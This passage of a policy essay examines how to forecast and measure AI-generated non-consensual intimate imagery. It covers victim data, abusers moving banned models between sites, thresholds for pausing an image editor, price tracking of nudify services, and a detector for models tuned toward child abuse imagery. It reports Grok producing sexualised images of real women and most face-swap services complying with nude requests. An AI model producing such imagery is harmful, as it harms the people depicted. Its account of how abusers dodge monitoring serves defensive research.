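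*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compares the Reddit images of December 2017 with the Grok images of December 2025. The technology had changed from small programs by independent developers to huge models owned by large companies, but the victims were still mostly women. Ghosh and colleagues found the same bias on Civitai, where they counted 289 women and 31 men among the people named in deepfake requests.

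Early data were a worse guide to which women would be targeted. Almost all the women in the pornographic videos Deeptrace examined were actors and musicians. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine et al., 2026) cites a study of the forum 4chan in which 55.8% of the people targeted for "nudification" were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The studies may not be strictly comparable, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily. Early face-swapping needed many pictures of the victim, which made celebrities easier targets, but newer tools need only one. A forecast based on the early data would have failed because this constraint disappeared, not because abusers' preferences changed. There was also some warning of the shift, as the company ActiveFence found that threads about making intimate images of private individuals rose by 400% between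 2022 and 2023.

Demand can be visible before tools can satisfy it, since people post requests and offer money for things they can't make themselves. *My body is not your Porn* (2026) describes a South Korean schoolboy who first paid someone for a deepfake of two 15-year-old girls, then learned the technique, made 177 images and sold them on Telegram. What sellers offer can also give early warning. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*, written in spring 2025, reported that more and more services were offering to turn one photograph into a short explicit video. The IWF published its first large count of abuse videos that summer, so anyone tracking these offers had a few weeks' or months' notice.

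### Where adoption curves fail

Adoption curves most often fail as warnings because adoption rises without a matching rise in harm, as seems to have happened with AI-written spam. The 2026 campaign ads may prove to be another case.

Rare, severe acts happen too seldom to form a curve. Suppose a kind of catastrophic attack happens once every ten years on average, and AI has doubled the rate. The chance of seeing no attack for five years would still be 37%, compared with 61% if AI had made no difference. Five years without an attack would therefore be very weak evidence of safety, and waiting for enough attacks to plot a trend would be absurd. Tests of what a model can do are more useful for such risks.

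People also change their behaviour when someone is watching. Mai and colleagues, who include researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, point out that most public signals about open-weight models come from labels and descriptions written by uploaders. Uploaders can easily falsify these, and the signals disappear when models move to file-sharing sites or private chats. Kamachee and colleagues report that after Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users archived over 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face. A count on Civitai alone would have suggested that the problem was shrinking. Wang and colleagues likewise found that copies keep such models available after a site removes them.

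Publishing an indicator makes this worse, because abusers learn what to avoid. Researchers who find a security flaw normally tell the software's maker first and publish after the fix. Mai and colleagues explain that this doesn't work with "nudify" services, whose owners profit from the abuse and would use the notice to escape detection.

One partial answer is to measure something that uploaders can't relabel. Mai and colleagues describe a method for judging whether someone has specialised an image model's add-on for child abuse images. The method feeds random noise through the model and add-on and examines the pattern of activity inside the network, without ever producing a picture. A hosting site could run this check on every upload and publish the flagged share of all uploads for forecasters to use. The method still needs testing against people who deliberately try to defeat it.

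Some apparent growth comes from advertising. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* counted almost 290,000 mentions of these tools on X between June 2020 and July 2025. A major spike in mid-2023 came mostly from suspected automated adverts, many of which used the names of defunct apps to attract people searching for them. A forecaster would have mistaken the activity of a few sellers' bots for a surge in interest. Apparent falls can also be misleading. ISD easily found "nudify" apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026 but found none with the same searches in June. The companies had acted against the apps, and users may have gone elsewhere.

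Finally, people keep misreading data long after someone has explained it. *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* (Zewe) counts all of NCMEC's 2025 AI-related reports as reports of AI-generated abuse material, including those from Amazon's scan of its training data.

### Designing a threshold

An indicator is useful only if it leads someone to act, so it needs a named population, a denominator, a threshold and an action that the people responsible have agreed on beforehand. Sarma and colleagues recommend similar triggers for artificial general intelligence that are "concrete and tied to observable indicators". In one of their examples, planners should revise any assumption of slow progress once AI systems automate more than half of AI research.

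Under one possible rule for an image editor, the company would give access to 1,000 randomly chosen users each week and have people review their flagged requests. If at least six of those users had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person without that person's consent, the company would stop adding users until it had improved the filter. Flashpoint's finding that AI-related mentions rose by 1,500% in a month has none of the four parts, so nobody could say what to do in response.

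The choice of six is a compromise. Suppose the company can tolerate two abusers per 1,000 users but wants to catch a rate of ten per 1,000. The number of abusers in any one group will vary by chance.

| Number of abusers that triggers a pause | Chance of a pause when the true rate is 2 per 1,000 | Chance of a pause when the true rate is 10 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 99% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 93% |
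| 10 | Under 0.01% | 54% |

With a false alarm rate of 1.7%, a company that checked a new group every week would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing was wrong. That may be acceptable if the company responds to an alarm by pausing for a week, but it is much too high if the response is to withdraw a product or call the police. Before taking either of those steps, the company should confirm the result in a second group.

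The threshold also has to allow for response time. If misuse doubles every d days and a response takes r days, misuse will grow by a factor of 2^(r/d) before the response takes effect. If misuse doubles every month and a response takes four months, that factor is 16, so anyone who wants to keep abuse below 16,000 images a month has to start responding before it reaches 1,000.

Grok's output rose about fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next, equivalent to doubling every 2.4 days. At that speed, a company that needed ten days to respond would have had to start responding when abuse was about one-nineteenth of the level it wanted to prevent. For a legislature that needs 11 months, no threshold would have been low enough to give enough warning. The company's own staff therefore have to deal with fast-moving misuse on a large platform, and lawmakers can do more by requiring safeguards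 before a release than by tracking use afterward.

### Tracking the price of illicit images

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* proposes tracking the prices of illicit image services, which works only if those prices change when guardrails get stronger or weaker.

The available price data are scattered. One seller in 2023 charged a dollar for a fake nude, and ISD found prices from $1 per image in 2026. *My body is not your Porn* reports prices in South Korea as low as about 2,000 won (less than $2) per image and 13,000 won (less than $10) per video. These figures suggest that the price of a single image barely changed in three years, even though the tools improved enormously and the audience grew. The price was already too close to zero to fall much further, so tracking it would not have revealed any of that growth. Many services also give away the first few images and sell the rest by subscription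 or in bundles of virtual coins, which makes the price per image hard to calculate.

Prices for custom videos have more room to change, but the data are poor. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) examined 830 threads in which people offered to pay for deepfakes and found only 58 posts that mentioned a price. Those prices ranged from $1 to $1,500 and averaged $87.50. With so few prices, one more request at $1,500 would have raised the average to about $111.

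In a press release, Kaspersky (2025) used a careless comparison to claim that deepfake services had become 400 times cheaper. Its earlier research had found prices of $300 to $20,000 per minute of video, and the new adverts started at $50. The factor of 400 comes from dividing the highest old price by the lowest new one. Comparing the lowest prices gives a factor of six, but even that sets a price per minute against a starting price for a different product, since the newer services altered video during a live call.

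Prices also need a measure of use beside them, because the same change can have opposite causes.

| Price | Use of paid services | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The images have become easier to make |
| Falls | Falls | Fewer customers, or a free alternative |
| Rises | Falls | Guardrails or policing are working |
| Rises | Rises | Demand is growing faster than supply |

The second row is the dangerous one because an analyst with only the price data could not tell whether abuse was rising or falling. When Grok began making sexualised pictures of real women for free, paid services could have lost customers and pricing power while abuse reached a record.

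Price tracking would work best if researchers recorded the same sellers' prices every month for a fixed task that is still difficult, such as making a realistic ten-second video of a private person from one photograph. A price rise after a new safeguard would then be fairly good evidence that the safeguard had made abuse harder. Researchers can lawfully record advertised prices, but they can't buy the videos to check their quality, so they would have trouble telling whether a lower price meant a cheaper video of the same quality or a worse one.

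The share of services that comply with abusive requests may be a better measure of guardrails. In a study cited by Mai and colleagues, researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put faces onto nude images, and 70% complied. Repeating the test every few months would show how that share changes across the same set of services, but it would also risk creating illegal images. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to authorise organisations to run such tests, but the scheme is not yet in operation.

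### Who uses such thresholds now

Governments sometimes attach duties to adoption. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to meet stricter rules. That rule specifies a population, a threshold and an action, but it measures a service's size, not how many people misuse it. Leading developers' published safety frameworks mostly rely on tests of what a model can do. OpenAI came somewhat closer to a rule based on misuse when it widened access to DALL-E 2 week by week, but it didn't announce a misuse rate at which it would stop.

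It is unclear whether any developer or government now ties a decision to a measured rate of illicit adoption. Companies may well have unpublished internal limits, and they have good reason to keep them secret if abusers would otherwise stay just below them.

Ding and colleagues propose a shared database that would track 11 kinds of technology involved in non-consensual imagery, from training data and models to app stores and payment processors. It would help researchers notice when abuse moves between sites, which they would miss by counting abuse on only one. Choosing what to track is harder. Mai and colleagues imagine a regulator who wants to know how widely people are using an open-weight model for abuse, and in November 2026 they still listed as unsolved which public signals predict malicious use. A company with a closed service has less reason to wait for an answer, because it can count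 abusive requests directly.
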